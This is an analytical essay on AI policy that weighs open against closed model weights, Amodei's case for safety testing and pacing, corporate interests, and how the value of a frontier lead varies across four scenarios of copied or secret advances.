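Amodei gave his reasons in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret, and he thinks it hardly matters whether such a government also publishes some weights. His other fear is misuse in cyber or biological attacks. Open weights make such attacks harder to prevent, but stopping American businesses from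 using them would not stop criminals. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The letter argues that openness improves security by comparing open models to open-source software, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. When an outsider finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers publish a fix and users install it because they want to be safe. The developer of an open model that helps with attacks can also publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. Openness can still help defenders study models and protect their own systems. Amodei argues that this won't be enough in biology, where a capable model might help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly while vaccines take years to make and distribute. Patching software is much faster,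 so the letter may be right about some cyber risks even if Amodei is right about biological ones.

He acknowledges that his proposal for testing would have to include China to be effective. Otherwise, an American law could delay an American open model while a similar Chinese one remained available for download.

All the parties had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when there are many developers and hosts. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and that many of the letter's backers wanted to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. DoorDash, another signer, uses Chinese open models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and were preparing to go public, so restrictions on cheap competitors would have helped them. Amodei conceded that a ban would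 protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his aim. David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules to keep out smaller ones.

These interests were less opposed than the argument suggested. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and AMD bought shares in Anthropic in November, as The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports, and Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion. These companies can profit from both open and closed models.

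The administration backed away from a ban. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes an unpublished framework that lets companies volunteer closed models for review before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, but policy on Chinese models was still "far from resolved".

The House report of November recommended chip controls and action against distillation. It also recommended a national programme for American open models, which would offer public computing power, government customers and legal access to frontier models for training. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate the legal access, since it amounts to lawful distillation of their products. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve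 access to open-weight AI models*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the policy could easily change again.

### How long a lead has to last

Commercially, the value of a lead depends on how long it lasts compared with how long the economy takes to use the new technology. Suppose that use of a new ability grows in a straight line for $T$ years, by which time it is worth $V$ a year. If one laboratory is the only supplier for the first $L$ years, the value created in that period is

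$$\int_0^L \frac{Vt}{T}\,dt = \frac{VL^2}{2T}$$

The total over all $T$ years is $VT/2$, so the laboratory's exclusive period accounts for $(L/T)^2$ of it. If adoption takes ten years, a four-month lead accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the total and a three-year lead for 9 per cent. If AGI itself helped companies adopt it within two years, the share for a four-month lead would rise to nearly 3 per cent.

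Real leaders do better than this, because they release a new model before the old one loses its advantage. The formula is also not useful for wars or cyber-attacks, where a short lead might decide the outcome before most people had adopted anything. Both the size of the next decisive advance and how long it stays private therefore matter to policy, and they can combine in four ways.

### A small advance that rivals copy

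Much of the progress in training data since 2019 seems to have been of this kind. Frontier models are worth a premium on difficult work for a few months at a time, but the open ecosystem is worth more to the economy as a whole, because nearly all the use comes after others have copied the frontier models.

The best case for public funding of open models is that users gain a lot from them, but competition among hosts leaves developers with too little revenue to pay for the next one. The Manhattan Institute proposes a cheaper way to get more of them. Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. Under the proposal, they would get it in return for publishing capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. The institute acknowledges that it would be difficult to find models good enough to compete with Chinese ones but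 safe enough to publish.

Merging the Western laboratories would achieve little, since rivals would soon copy whatever the merged project found. It would also end the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic that helps keep prices down.

Slowing down is hard for the leader because its lead is so short. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time to work on alignment. But if the leaders stretched one year of progress over two, a follower four months behind that kept its old pace would reach the same point after 16 months, eight months before they did.

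That calculation assumes the follower doesn't need the leaders, but the record of open models suggests it does need them. If having fewer new results to copy also cut its pace by half, it would take 32 months and remain behind. Nobody knows how far its pace would fall. Amodei's plan doesn't rely on this effect. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, an industry agreement on pace, and international cooperation. The evaluators are the only part Anthropic committed to without waiting for others.

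### A small advance that its owner keeps

A single secret of this size matters little, but a company can accumulate many. If one did, open models would remain good enough for settled uses such as sorting emails, but would fall further behind in work where the best model is worth its price. Public money for open models would mostly protect users against high prices and the sudden withdrawal of closed models. Funding research that anyone can read might do more to narrow the gap, because it would reduce the share of progress that stays private, which is crucial to Kokotajlo's argument.

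A merger would let laboratories pool their secrets, but the benefit is easy to overestimate. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each have ten improvements that the other lacks, and each improvement makes training 5 per cent more efficient. Merging would multiply each company's efficiency by 1.63. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, that is a one-time gain of about three months of progress. The real figure would probably be lower, because some of the secrets would overlap and, as Gundlach and colleagues found, improvements often add less in combination than separately.

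If others couldn't copy them, the leaders could slow down more safely, because their lead would grow each year. But they would have to be sure that their secrets were safe, and a company usually finds out about a leak after it has happened.

### A large advance that rivals copy

The transformer is the obvious precedent for a breakthrough that leads to AGI. Whoever has the idea first may earn an enormous amount for a few months or years, and afterwards most of the gains go to the people who use it well. If the idea's benefits grow with scale, as the transformer's did, only a few companies could train the best versions, and the wider ecosystem would depend on one of them publishing its weights.

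Open models would be both most useful and most dangerous here, because new abilities to design viruses and medicines would spread equally quickly. Funding should therefore depend on the results of pre-release tests. Some of the money might be better spent on vaccines and secure software than on another open model, since defenders would have only months to prepare.

A merged Western project would help if better security could stop the copying. Otherwise, it would mainly reduce the number of groups looking for faults. A slowdown would have to come early, because once several countries know how to build such a system, a pause in California no longer delays development much. Amodei's international agreement would therefore have to exist before the discovery.

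### A large advance that its owner keeps

This is the full breakthrough view, and such a lead could give its holder what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Revenue would badly understate the leading model's value, since its owner might gain more by using it for research or military power than by selling it. Free models would still help hospitals and small firms, but they could not restrain that owner. Funding free models in advance would be useful mainly if it made the secret behind the breakthrough easier for outsiders to rediscover.

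Governments would be most tempted to merge the Western projects in this case. Forethought has tentatively argued against having a single Western AGI project. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but China might respond by racing harder. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would have fewer places to attack but be a more attractive target. Forethought's main objection is that merging would concentrate power by removing rival laboratories that can check one another. That objection is strongest when the advance is large and stays secret. The best reply is that one company might end up far ahead anyway, with less public oversight than a government project. Strong outside supervision of several companies seems better than a merger, at least until one is clearly pulling ahead.

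With a three-year lead, a developer could spend three years on one year's progress, giving Amodei the two extra years he wants, and still finish a year before the next developer. It might or might not choose to do so. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and release, and not to bend to business or political pressure.

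Anthropic's ownership makes the promise more credible than most. The founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so ordinary shareholders can't force the company to hurry. Its suppliers constrain it more, because some of its computing contracts require payment even if it uses less capacity than it ordered. But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, nearly twice what its commitments require over the following year, and it could keep selling its existing models during a pause. If its lead were secure, it could probably afford to stop training for a year.
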